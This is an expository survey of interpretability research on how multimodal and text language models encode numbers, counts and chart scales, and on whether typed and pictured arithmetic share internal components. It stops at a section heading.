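# How multimodal language models represent numerals, object counts and chart scales, and how they reuse these representations

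## How vision-language models take in images and numbers

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. The wider term, multimodal language model, also covers models that accept audio. A user can give a vision-language model a photograph of a fruit bowl and ask how many apples the bowl holds, or upload a sales chart and ask for the March figure. To answer in text, the model has to get a number from pixels, and at some point it represents that number as a pattern in the vectors (long lists of values) it computes with. Since 2025, several research groups have looked for these patterns. They ask which layer of the model contains the number, whether the answer depends on it, and whether the pattern for five apples has anything in common with the pattern for a written 5.

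### From pixels to a word

Suppose the bowl holds five apples, the question is "How many apples are there?", and the model is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has about three billion parameters. It comes from the Chinese company Alibaba and is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it.

The software first cuts the image into a grid of square patches, 14 pixels on a side, so a photograph of 448 by 448 pixels yields 1,024 patches. The grid is the same wherever the apples are, so one apple may cover dozens of patches, and a single patch may contain the edges of two apples. The survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) lists a diagnostic test, CountingTricks, that links some counting errors to this division into patches.

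A vision encoder, a neural network that runs before any language processing, turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers where patches exchange information. By the last layer, a patch's vector also reflects its surroundings. It can represent the patch as red, curved and part of something round that continues to the left. A small network called the projector then merges each two-by-two block of patches into one vector and converts it to the length the language layers use, which is 2,048 values in this model. The result is 256 image tokens, each representing a 28-by-28-pixel square of the photograph.

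The question takes fewer steps to process than the image. A tokeniser splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector for each. The model then puts all the tokens in one sequence, with the image tokens before the question tokens, and processes both kinds in the same way from then on.

Thirty-six language layers follow. Every position in the row has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector instead of overwriting it. A layer does two things. Its attention heads copy information from one position to another, and its feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position by itself. For position *i* and layer *n*:

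*h*(*i*, *n*) = *h*(*i*, *n* − 1) + attention output + feed-forward output

The values that these vectors take on one particular input are the model's activations.

Attention in these layers passes information only from earlier positions to later ones. Because the image tokens come before the question, the language layers process them identically whether the user asks about the apples or the colour of the bowl. Any information the answer needs from the image must therefore move to later positions, and finally to the last one, where the model generates its reply. This is why researchers who look for a count report both the layer and the position where they found it.

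At that last position, the output layer compares the final vector with a stored direction, called a readout direction, for each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, or logit, and a token with a high score, ideally "5" or "five", becomes the next piece of the answer. The model appends this token to the row and runs again to choose the next one.

The Qwen models split written numbers into single digits, so "52" takes up two positions and the model has to output the 5 before the 2. Researchers looking for a representation of 52 in the activations therefore have to choose which position to examine. Meta's Llama 3 models have a single token for each whole number up to 999, so researchers don't face that choice for those numbers.

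Some models keep the image vectors out of the shared row. In Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, about one in five language layers is a cross-attention layer, in which the text positions fetch information directly from the image vectors. Such a model has no image positions in its residual stream, so an experimenter who wants to change what it takes from the picture has to change either the image vectors or what the text positions fetch from them.

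### Numerals, numerosities and axis scales

A price tag that reads "52" shows a numeral, which is a written number. A group of five apples has a numerosity, which is how many apples there are, regardless of any word or digit for it. The vertical axis of a sales chart has a scale, which is a rule that turns a position into a number. A bar that reaches the third gridline means 60 if the gridlines are 20 units apart, and three million if they are a million apart.

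Reading a numeral, counting objects and reading a bar chart make different demands on a model. A numeral sits in one place in the image, and the model only has to recognise it. No single patch shows that there are five apples, so the model has to combine information from many patches to represent their number. People also find this hard with larger sets. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) draws on an account from developmental psychology in which people take in up to about four items at a glance and have only an approximate sense of larger sets. In this account, children learn exact counting beyond four slowly, often by pointing at each thing in turn. To read a bar, the model has to combine at least two numerals on the axis, the distance between them, and the height of the bar.

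A model might process numerals, object counts and chart scales with separate components, or it might reuse some components across them. Suppose that certain attention heads and feed-forward parts add two to a written 5 when the model completes "5 + 2 =". If a picture of five apples produces the same internal pattern as the written digit, the same parts can do the addition when the model is asked "How many would there be with two more?" To test this, one could replace the pattern for the typed 5 with the pattern from the apple picture and see whether the model answers 7. If the model instead uses two unrelated codes that lead to the same result only at the output word "five", the swap should fail. For axis scales, reuse would mean that the model uses the same conversion from height to value to read one bar and to work out the difference between two.

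### Reading and changing activations

Researchers have four basic tools for such checks. Two of them read activations and two change them.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one for the fruit bowl, a researcher would run the model on a thousand photographs, each showing one to nine apples, save the vector at the last position after layer 17 for each photograph, and train the classifier to predict the number of apples from that vector. If the classifier is then right on 95% of new photographs, compared with 11% for guessing, the count is decodable at that layer.

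Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained probes of this kind on Qwen2.5-VL-3B at the output of the vision encoder, at layer 17 and at the final layer. One task was to count the holes in a picture of FrozenLake, a game in which a player crosses an icy grid. The probe on the encoder's output was 66% to 69% accurate, and the probe on layer 17 was 81% accurate. The layers in between probably rearranged the information into a form that a small classifier can pick up more easily, since the language layers receive the picture only through the encoder and can hardly contain more information about the holes than it passed on. So a probe's score measures how easy a quantity is to extract, and a low score is weak evidence that the quantity is missing.

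The logit lens needs no training. It takes the vector from a middle layer and feeds it straight to the output layer, skipping the layers in between. For the fruit bowl, the top-scoring token might be "the" after layer 10, "several" after layer 22 and "five" after layer 30, which would suggest that the model forms its answer late. The lens detects only information that lies along the readout directions, so it misses a count stored in some other direction, though a probe might find it.

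Neither tool shows that the model uses the information the tool finds. The vector from which the model answers a question about the number of apples may well also contain the colour of the tablecloth, but that doesn't mean the colour affects the count. A quantity is *decodable* if a probe can read it from the activations, and *used* if changing its representation changes the model's answer in the way we would expect from the represented content.

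In another task from Zhang and colleagues' study, the model had to report the values on number cards. The researchers trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for success in a card game, and its answers about the cards improved. A probe on the vision encoder's output read the values with 98 to 100% accuracy throughout this training, so the values were available from the start, but the model had not fully used them. Attention seems to be part of the reason. Before the extra training, an image token received on average about a third as much attention as a typical token in the input sequence. Adding a fixed bonus to the attention that image tokens receive, mostly in the later layers, gave the original model part of the improvement without changing its parameters. This is evidence about attention to the image in general, and it does not identify a particular vector that carries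 the number.

Activation patching tests which of a model's internal vectors affect its answer. The experimenter runs the model twice with the same question, once on a picture of five apples (the donor run) and once on a picture of three (the receiver run). During the receiver run, the experimenter replaces the vector at the last position after, say, layer 20 with the one saved from the donor run, and the remaining layers run as usual. If the answer changes from three to five, the copied vector held information that determines the count the model reports. Repeating the copy at every layer and position shows where that information is held at each layer. The copied vector also carries other information about the donor picture, which is one reason some experimenters swap only a few learned directions within it, known as a causal subspace.

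Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, without a donor run. For example, a researcher could average the activations over many pictures of five apples, subtract the average over pictures of four, and add a scaled version of the difference while the model processes a picture of four apples. If the model then answers five, the direction raises its count by one, at least near four. Further tests could check whether the same direction also turns seven into eight, or a typed 4 into a 5. The typed-digit test would examine whether the model reuses the direction across images and text. Scaling the direction too strongly can garble the model's output.

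### How well current models count and read charts

In early 2025 even the best models were poor at this. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the next size up from the model above, correctly answered 39% of the questions about quantity in computer-made images on the multiple-choice test in *VisNumBench* (Weng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Guessing would have given 25%, and people scored 96%.

The leading models have since improved a great deal, though unevenly. In 2026, Jia and colleagues tested nine models on pictures of black dots and measured how large a set each could count exactly at least 80% of the time. The limit was three dots for xAI's Grok 4.20, six for the small open-weight Qwen3-VL-8B, and 150 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro is uncertain (50 to 200). Photographs were harder. With two to ten objects in the picture, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact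 number 92% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B 62%. With eight to eighty objects, the best score was 52%, from Gemini 3.7 Flash, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 11%. Letting the models place a numbered tag on each object produced a statistically significant gain on the photographs with few objects for only one of the nine.

Even newer models struggle to count objects in scenes with mirrors and glass. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models on sets of about seven questions about the same scene, such as how many cats are visible and how many there really are when one also appears in a mirror. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered every question in a set correctly 13% of the time, compared with 96% for people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so 3.4% of the time, the same as Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters. This all-or-nothing scoring is harsh, but even when asked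 only for the number of visible appearances, where the average answer was about 11, Gemini 3.7 Flash was off by 2.7 on average.

Leading models make few errors on simple charts. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) includes a quiz that asks for one value from a chart, and most of the models that accept images scored 100%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 94.6% on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, but 82.7% on an extended version by the company Mercor. The second score may be lower because the extended version is harder or because the original questions appeared in training data.

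*Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 100 specialist charts of the kind that doctors, engineers and traders use, and includes only questions that at least one leading model had got wrong. In July 2026 the best score was 45%, and typical failures included misreading values on sparsely labelled axes. On Surge AI's current leaderboard for the test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%. Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer scores 17.2%.

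Studies of the models' internals cover the weaker end of this range. Probing and patching require access to the activations, which the companies behind the leading models do not give to outsiders, so researchers have mostly worked on open-weight models with one to 32 billion parameters. These models make many more mistakes with numbers than the best ones, and a finding about how Qwen2.5-VL-3B stores a count may or may not hold for Gemini 4 Argon.

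## How language models encode written numbers and reuse the code

Research on counting in vision-language models takes many of its methods and hypotheses from earlier work on written numbers in text-only language models. In several text-only models, the activations encode a written number such as 37 as a rough magnitude and a set of angles. The models use this code to add, and at least one also uses it to answer questions that contain no written sum, such as which month comes six months after August.

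### A magnitude and a set of angles

Some language models use circles to encode numbers, much as decimal notation splits a number into digits. If a model instead stored every number as a distance along a single direction in the residual stream, a little noise would turn 37 into 36 or 38. Decimal notation avoids this problem because each digit has only ten possible values.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted a formula to the activations of three open-weight models with six to eight billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. At the position of a written number *a*, the formula is:

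helix(*a*) = *C* · *B*(*a*)

*B*(*a*) = [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for each *T* in 2, 5, 10, 100]

*B*(*a*) has nine entries, the first of which is the number itself and gives the magnitude. The other eight form four cosine and sine pairs. Each pair gives a position on a circle, and its period, *T*, is how far one has to count to go round that circle once. The matrix *C* converts the nine entries into a vector with as many dimensions as the residual stream. With one circle the formula describes an ordinary helix, the shape of a spring, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix.

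Numbers with the same last digit share a position on the period-10 circle, and the period-2 circle separates even numbers from odd ones. To add two numbers, a model can add their angles and drop any complete turns. For 37 + 25:

| Circle | 37 | 25 | Sum of the angles | What the sum gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0.5 turns | 0.5 turns | 1.0, so 0 | The answer is even |
| Period 5 | 0.4 turns | 0 turns | 0.4 | Remainder 2 after dividing by 5 |
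| Period 10 | 0.7 turns | 0.5 turns | 1.2, so 0.2 | The last digit is 2 |
| Period 100 | 0.37 turns | 0.25 turns | 0.62 | The last two digits are 62 |

The period-100 circle is enough in principle to get 62, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 36 degrees on the period-10 circle. A noisy reading of the period-100 circle might narrow the answer to between 59 and 65, and the last digit, read from the period-10 circle, then identifies 62. No circle in the table distinguishes 62 from 162, so the model needs the magnitude to tell them apart.

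### Evidence that addition depends on the code

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already found the short periods in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL on adding numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of new sums right. With the logit lens, they saw the answer form in stages. Between layers 20 and 30, the top-scoring number was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

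They then treated the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts as a mixture of waves over the possible answers, and filtered out either the waves with long periods or those with periods of about 10 or less. These were the model's scores afterwards:

| Outputs filtered | Without long periods | Without short periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Feed-forward only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
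| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors fit a model that combines a rough magnitude with an exact last digit. Removing the long-period components from the feed-forward outputs produced answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Removing the short-period components from the attention outputs produced answers that were off by less than 6. The extra training on sums may have sharpened this split between feed-forward and attention layers. However, Zhou and colleagues found the same short periods in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 without extra training, and 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10.

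Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their formula with a variant of activation patching. The donor and receiver runs had different first numbers, and instead of the donor's actual vector they copied in the vector that the formula predicts for the donor's number. They then measured how much this raised the logit of the donor's answer. The real vector raised it by 8.34 at the best layer, the helix by 7.21, an approximation from the nine directions along which the activations vary most by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. Deleting the helix directions from the residual stream hurt the model's addition about as much as deleting the whole vector.

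The helix did nearly as well for subtraction, but not for every task. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix raised the logit by 5.16, while the nine directions of greatest variation raised it by 6.65. The helix also did worse than those directions for whole-number division and for solving a simple equation. The models probably represent something about numbers that the formula leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced how GPT-J adds two numbers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix of the sum, and feed-forward layers 19 to 27 turn that into logits for the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, because adding angles resembles moving a clock's hand. They could not isolate the step that adds the angles, which would require multiplying values from the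 two numbers, as in something like the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. The evidence is therefore good that GPT-J represents the numbers and their sum as helices, but weaker on how it computes the sum's helix from the other two. The helix of the sum also explained less of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour than of the other two models'.

All three models read a one- or two-digit number as a single token. A model that splits numbers into digits, as the Qwen models do, needs another step to combine them. Models may not always use one code even for single-token numbers. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites work by Baeumel and colleagues that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds in models that read numbers as single tokens. In Google's Gemma 4, *Beyond the Readout* (2026) found circles for the last digit, but the addition and subtraction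 circles lie in only weakly aligned planes, and periodic directions do not fully account for the model's arithmetic.

### A collection of narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe the same kind of arithmetic differently in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They examined individual neurons, the units of the feed-forward layers. Each neuron responds to certain inputs by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream.

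When Llama-3-8B computes 226 − 68, neurons that respond to different patterns each raise the logit of 158 slightly, and together they make it the top answer. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

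About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for the model to do arithmetic. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell more on problems that the rule covers than on others. The effect was partial because other rules also support the right answer. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, both at the end of training and earlier.

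Nikankin and colleagues regard the periodic code as one part of a more complex mechanism, but the two accounts largely overlap in individual neurons. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 2 follows a narrow rule and also marks one position on the period-10 circle. Likewise, a neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 gives a rough magnitude. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to about 4,600 GPT-J neurons as waves in the two numbers and their sum. When these replaced the real inputs, GPT-J kept about 75% of its accuracy.

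The main disagreement is over whether the rules add up to an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues argue that they don't, because an algorithm would work on every problem and these models make mistakes. Missing rules did not cause the mistakes, since problems that Llama-3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker. That pattern would also fit an algorithm running on noisy components, so it doesn't settle the question. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in the rule types, which people chose by looking for patterns they could recognise.

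### Addition without a written sum

If a model has components for adding, it might use them wherever a text calls for addition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such reuse in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million features, units that are each active on few inputs and often easier to interpret than neurons.

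Researchers found two paths that a language model uses to compute 36 + 59. One gives a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. The other includes a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, and this feature promotes answers that end in 5. Together the two paths give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

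The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations, one observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. In a list of references, the feature was active just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model changed the year to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. The test is convincing, but it covers only one example. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and the examples they present are among the successes.

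Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested reuse more systematically by asking Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?", along with similar ones about weekdays and hours. They found that Llama adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Earlier work had found that language models represent the months on a circle, but Llama did not answer by moving six steps round it.

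They first learned a causal subspace for each quantity and swapped its coordinates between runs. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, swapping the coordinates for the starting month changed the answer as expected more than 95% of the time. Just after it, these swaps succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, while swapping the answer's coordinates now worked almost every time. So this component combines the two inputs, and it does the same for typed sums. A circle of months did not reappear at the last position until layers 22 to 25.

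They then patched between tasks. When they copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, at a rate close to its normal accuracy on such questions. When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated typed sum, the model gave 14, or sometimes 114. This worked for over 60% of the month questions, counting answers with extra hundreds as successes. If the copied vector carries mainly angles, that would explain the 114, since 14 and 114 have the same angle on every circle with a period of 2, 5, 10 or 100. Even when the model had named the wrong month, as it did for 20 months after October, the patched sum was right in 63% of cases, so the model often adds correctly but fails to convert the total into a month.

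Researchers using probes trained only on typed sums also found directions that steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to multiply the change to the activations by ten, so other information in them probably contributes to these answers too.

Layer 18's contribution to addition comes mostly from 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in its feed-forward part. When the researchers switched off these neurons, accuracy on typed sums fell from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the others in that feed-forward part instead lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons divide into groups, each with its own period. Two of them track whether the sum is even or odd, and without them the model more often gives a neighbouring answer. A few neurons with narrow rules therefore make up the circles, which partly reconciles the two accounts of arithmetic, at least for addition in this model. Feucht and colleagues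 did not study other models, test questions that count backwards, or trace how the model turns 14 into February.

### Similar periods across models

The same periods appear in many models. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the stored vectors with which a model begins processing the numbers 0 to 999. They measured how strongly these vectors repeat at each period and found peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in every system, including Meta's Llama 4, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, language models with other designs, and word vectors from the 2010s. Even simple counts of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same peaks.

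However, a peak at period 10 does not guarantee that the last digit is easy to read. The peak's strength depends only on how far apart the average representations are for the ten groups of numbers that share a last digit. If the representations within each group vary widely, the groups overlap and a probe cannot separate them. Fu and colleagues proved that the peak can be arbitrarily large while a linear probe does barely better than chance.

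The researchers also observed this in models of about 300 million parameters, all trained on the same ten billion tokens. A probe for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer, the standard design for language models, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A probe on an LSTM, an older design, scored at chance, although the LSTM had a stronger peak at period 10. When the researchers replaced each number in the training text with a random one drawn at the same overall frequencies, the transformer kept its peaks but the probe fell to chance. So the peaks come from how often numbers occur, and a readable last digit depends on the surrounding words and numbers.

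The stored vectors also affect how well a model learns to add. Zhou and colleagues trained the small version of GPT-2 on addition from scratch, and it reached 54% accuracy. It reached 100% when they used number vectors from an already trained model and held them fixed.

### Counting characters in a line

Some text tasks require a model to count items in a list or characters in a line because the text doesn't give the number. For example, a model has to predict where each line ends in a document with fixed-width lines. The tokens it receives don't have their lengths marked, so it must add up their characters, compare the total with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

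Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts. They averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve. Six directions account for 95% of the variation. Ten features divide the curve into overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges widen as the count grows. A linear probe predicts the count well (R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect), even though the curve is not straight. Another set of probes was typically off by about five characters, so the count is approximate.

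Two interventions showed that the model uses the curve. When the researchers deleted the six directions, the model's predictions got much worse only where a line break came next. They also took a text that ended 42 characters into its line and replaced the average activation for 42 with the averages for other counts, and the model's tendency to break the line changed accordingly.

To detect the end of a line, certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up with the curve for the line width, with a small offset. A head then attends more to the previous line break when only a few characters are left. Several heads with different offsets give a finer estimate than one could. The researchers disrupted the counting by inserting "@@", a marker from files that record code changes. Some of the heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the probability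 of a line break fell sharply from 0.79. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had a milder effect.

This curve also looks like a helix from some angles, but Gurnee and colleagues explain its ripples without referring to decimal digits. Similar ripples appear in a simple simulation that packs many points into a few dimensions while keeping neighbours close and others apart. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that, in a model before further training, a fixed helix explained only 18% of the variation in the character-count curve between 20 and 300 characters. Deleting the helix directions had little effect on shorter lines but increased the errors on wider ones. Models may therefore encode character counts in a different shape from written numbers.

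### Numbers as strings of digits

A written number is also a string of characters, and sometimes it serves only as a label, like the emergency number 911. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with the difference between the numbers' logarithms, which reflects size, and with edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. For example, 100 and 200 are one edit apart.

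On average, the two measures together explained 73% of the variation in the ratings. Size alone explained 61% and edit distance alone 21%. Edit distance still explained 16% when the prompt labelled the numbers as integers, and 31% when it labelled them as strings. Both kinds of distance could also be decoded from Llama-3.1-8B's activations.

The mixture can cause practical errors. In one task, models had to choose the test tube whose concentration was closest to a target. If the target was 331, the options might be 231, which differs by one digit, and 357, which is much closer in value. The models sometimes chose the option with the more similar digits. Part of this bias may come from the periodic code, because 231 and 331 differ by exactly 100 and so have the same angle at each of the code's periods up to 100.

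Comparing numbers in text and images is complicated because the activations for a typed 5 can encode the character as well as the quantity, while a picture of five apples contains no character. If an experimenter copies the whole activation vector from one to the other and the model's answer does not change accordingly, the model may still represent the quantity in the same way in both.

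## Sums typed as text and sums shown in an image

A picture of the printed sum "17 + 35" contains the same digits as the typed sum, so the model has to read digits before it adds, but not count objects. Printed sums are therefore a simple test of whether the model represents a number the same way for text and images. If it does, its internal pattern for 52 after a typed "17 + 35" should match the one after a picture of "91 − 39". In the models that researchers have examined, the match is partial. Numbers have nearly the same arrangement relative to one another in both cases, but the directions that represent them only partly overlap, and different components do much of the computation.

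### Separate components for the same task

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested three open-weight models (Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B) on five tasks, each with a typed and a pictured version. One task was arithmetic with two two-digit numbers, and its pictured version showed the problem in large black type on a white background. Qwen2-VL-7B got 99.2% of the typed problems right but only 67.6% of the pictured ones. Gemma-3-12B scored 99.0% and 87.5%, and Pixtral-12B did poorly on both (25.7% and 22.7%).

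The researchers then looked for the components behind each version, counting each attention head and each feed-forward neuron as a separate component at every position in the prompt. Patching them one by one would take too long, so they estimated each component's effect from gradients, which measure how much the answer's logit responds to a small change in an activation. They ranked the components by this estimate and took the smallest top-ranked set that passed a test, called a circuit. In the test, the set ran normally while every other component received its activation from a prompt with a different answer, and the model had to keep over 80% of its preference for the right answer. The arithmetic circuits contained 1% to 6% of all components for typed problems and 3% to 7% for pictured ones.

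A prompt in this study has three parts: the data (here, the typed or pictured problem), the question, and the last position, where the model starts its answer. Nikankin and colleagues measured how much the two circuits overlap in each part, on a scale where 0% is the overlap of two random circuits of the same sizes and 100% means identical circuits. Averaged over all tasks and models, the overlap was close to zero in the data, 12% in the question and 38% at the last position. Low overlap is unsurprising in the data, since pixels and typed characters are such different inputs, but it is odder in the question, which has the same wording in both versions.

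To test whether different components can do the same job, the researchers swapped components between the circuits for typed and pictured problems. Each circuit worked almost as well with the other's question components, or with the other's components at the last position. With the other's data components, it did no better than with random ones. So the models process typed and pictured problems differently at first, but after that either set of components can finish the task.

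Nikankin and colleagues suspected that the data in an image takes a useful form too late. They compared each image token with the tokens of the matching typed prompt and found that their similarity increased from layer to layer. By the time it was high, later positions had already copied the image information they use.

They tested this idea with back-patching, which saves the image tokens' activations from a later layer and inserts them into an earlier layer during a second run on the same picture. For arithmetic, the best setting moved activations from around layer 11 to around layer 7 in Qwen2-VL-7B, and from layer 32 to layer 5 in Gemma-3-12B. Back-patching raised accuracy on pictured tasks by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap between pictures and text. Repeating it several times made accuracy worse in all but one combination of model and task.

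Back-patching also gives the image tokens extra processing, which could help by itself. The researchers therefore back-patched typed prompts too, and the gain was smaller than for images in about 79% of cases. This comparison is weak for arithmetic, because two of the three models already solved 99% of the typed problems and had almost no room to improve. The 4.6-point gain is also the best result from many pairs of layers, so it would probably be somewhat smaller on new problems.

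### Reading the digits and computing with them

A model can get a pictured problem wrong by misreading a digit, or by reading every digit correctly and then miscalculating. To separate these causes, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, generated 10,000 multiplication problems and prepared each one as typed text, a picture and a sound recording. The set is publicly available on Hugging Face's *MultimodalMathBenchmarks* page. When asked only to report the numbers, the models were more than 99% accurate in every format, even where their multiplication was much worse. The paper doesn't break that figure down by model.

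To compare problems of different difficulty, Balter and colleagues defined an arithmetic load:

load = (total digits in both numbers) × (non-zero digits in both numbers)

For 47 × 36 the load is 4 × 4 = 16. A three-digit number times a four-digit number, with no zeros, has a load of 49. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's results and calculated the load at which it would get half the problems right:

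| Model | Typed numerals | Picture of numerals | Picture of number words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 52 | 52 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74 | 75 | 74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 67 | 61 |
| Grok 4.20 | 70 | 62 | 51 |

For most of these models, the length of the numbers matters far more than the format. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 lose more accuracy with pictures, especially pictures of number words. The curves are rough summaries and explain less than 40% of the variation in Qwen3-VL-235B's answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro is missing from the table because it made no errors up to a load of 100. It began to fail at a load of around 360, which corresponds to multiplying two ten-digit numbers, and it used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models.

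These results are compatible with the large gap that Nikankin and colleagues found in Qwen2-VL-7B. That model is older and smaller, and a model can read numbers correctly but too late to calculate with them. It can use all its layers to recognise a digit it only has to report, but to multiply, it must recognise the digit early enough for later layers to use it.

Balter and colleagues also tested whether the two Qwen3-VL models use different methods for typed and pictured problems. They added short continuations to each problem, such as a sentence that proposes splitting one number into tens and ones, and measured the probability each model assigned to them. Both models favoured splitting over column multiplication and over rounding in both formats, though some of the margins were small. Qwen3-VL-235B also assigned a higher probability to a correct intermediate step than to a similar wrong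 one every time in both formats, but the gap was about three times as large for typed problems. These results suggest that the models use the same method in both formats, but they are only indirect evidence of what happens inside the models.

### Finding directions that control the answer

*Beyond the Readout*, an October 2026 study by researchers at the Autonomous University of Barcelona and Apple, directly examines the internal representation of the number in Gemma 4 12B. The model has 48 language layers and a residual stream of 3,840 values per position. Text and images share this residual stream, so one can compare their directions without first aligning two separate networks.

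The researchers tested four conditions: typed addition, typed subtraction, pictured addition and pictured subtraction. The numbers and answers all ranged from 0 to 99, which allows 5,050 expressions for each operation. In the pictured conditions, the expression appeared in black type on a white square, and the accompanying text only asked for a number. The researchers switched off the model's written reasoning, so it had to answer immediately. They compared the formats using only expressions that the model got right in both.

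To find the directions that carry the answer, they used distributed alignment search, a method for learning a causal subspace. It starts with 22 random directions at layer 43, at the last position before the answer. The experimenter swaps the activations along these directions between two runs and checks how probable the donor run's answer has become. A training procedure then adjusts the directions to make that answer more probable, and leaves the model itself unchanged. In symbols, the swap is:

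*h*(new) = *h*(receiver) + *R* · (*R*ᵀ*h*(donor) − *R*ᵀ*h*(receiver))

Here *h* is the vector of 3,840 values, and *R* is a matrix whose 22 columns are the learned directions, each of length one and perpendicular to the others. Multiplying *h* by *R*ᵀ gives its coordinates along these directions. The bracketed term is the difference between the donor's coordinates and the receiver's, and *R* converts that difference into a change to the full vector. The part of *h* perpendicular to these directions stays the same. If the receiver's prompt is "17 + 14" and the donor's answer is 52, the model should write 52 instead of 31.

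The researchers chose 22 directions because that was the smallest of three sizes that kept at least 90% of the effect of 32 directions in all four conditions. They counted a swap as successful only if the model then wrote the donor's complete number. On new pairs, swaps succeeded 83.1% of the time for typed addition, 86.2% for typed subtraction, 74.7% for pictured addition and 69.3% for pictured subtraction. The search selects directions by how strongly they affect the answer, so it could find some that the model rarely uses on its own. The tests that follow are therefore more informative where they compare one condition with another.

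To measure how much of this control comes from the circles that encode written numbers, the researchers ranked the learned directions by how closely they match the periodic ones. The 11 closest directions recovered 23% of the full effect in Gemma and 84% in Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma's other 11 directions recovered about 7%, and the full effect required both groups. Pushing the activations along the circles made the intended number the top answer in 52% of attempts in Llama, but only about 5% in Gemma, which is chance level. Gemma has circles for both typed and pictured sums, but they lie in almost unrelated planes.

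### Why similarity scores cannot settle the question

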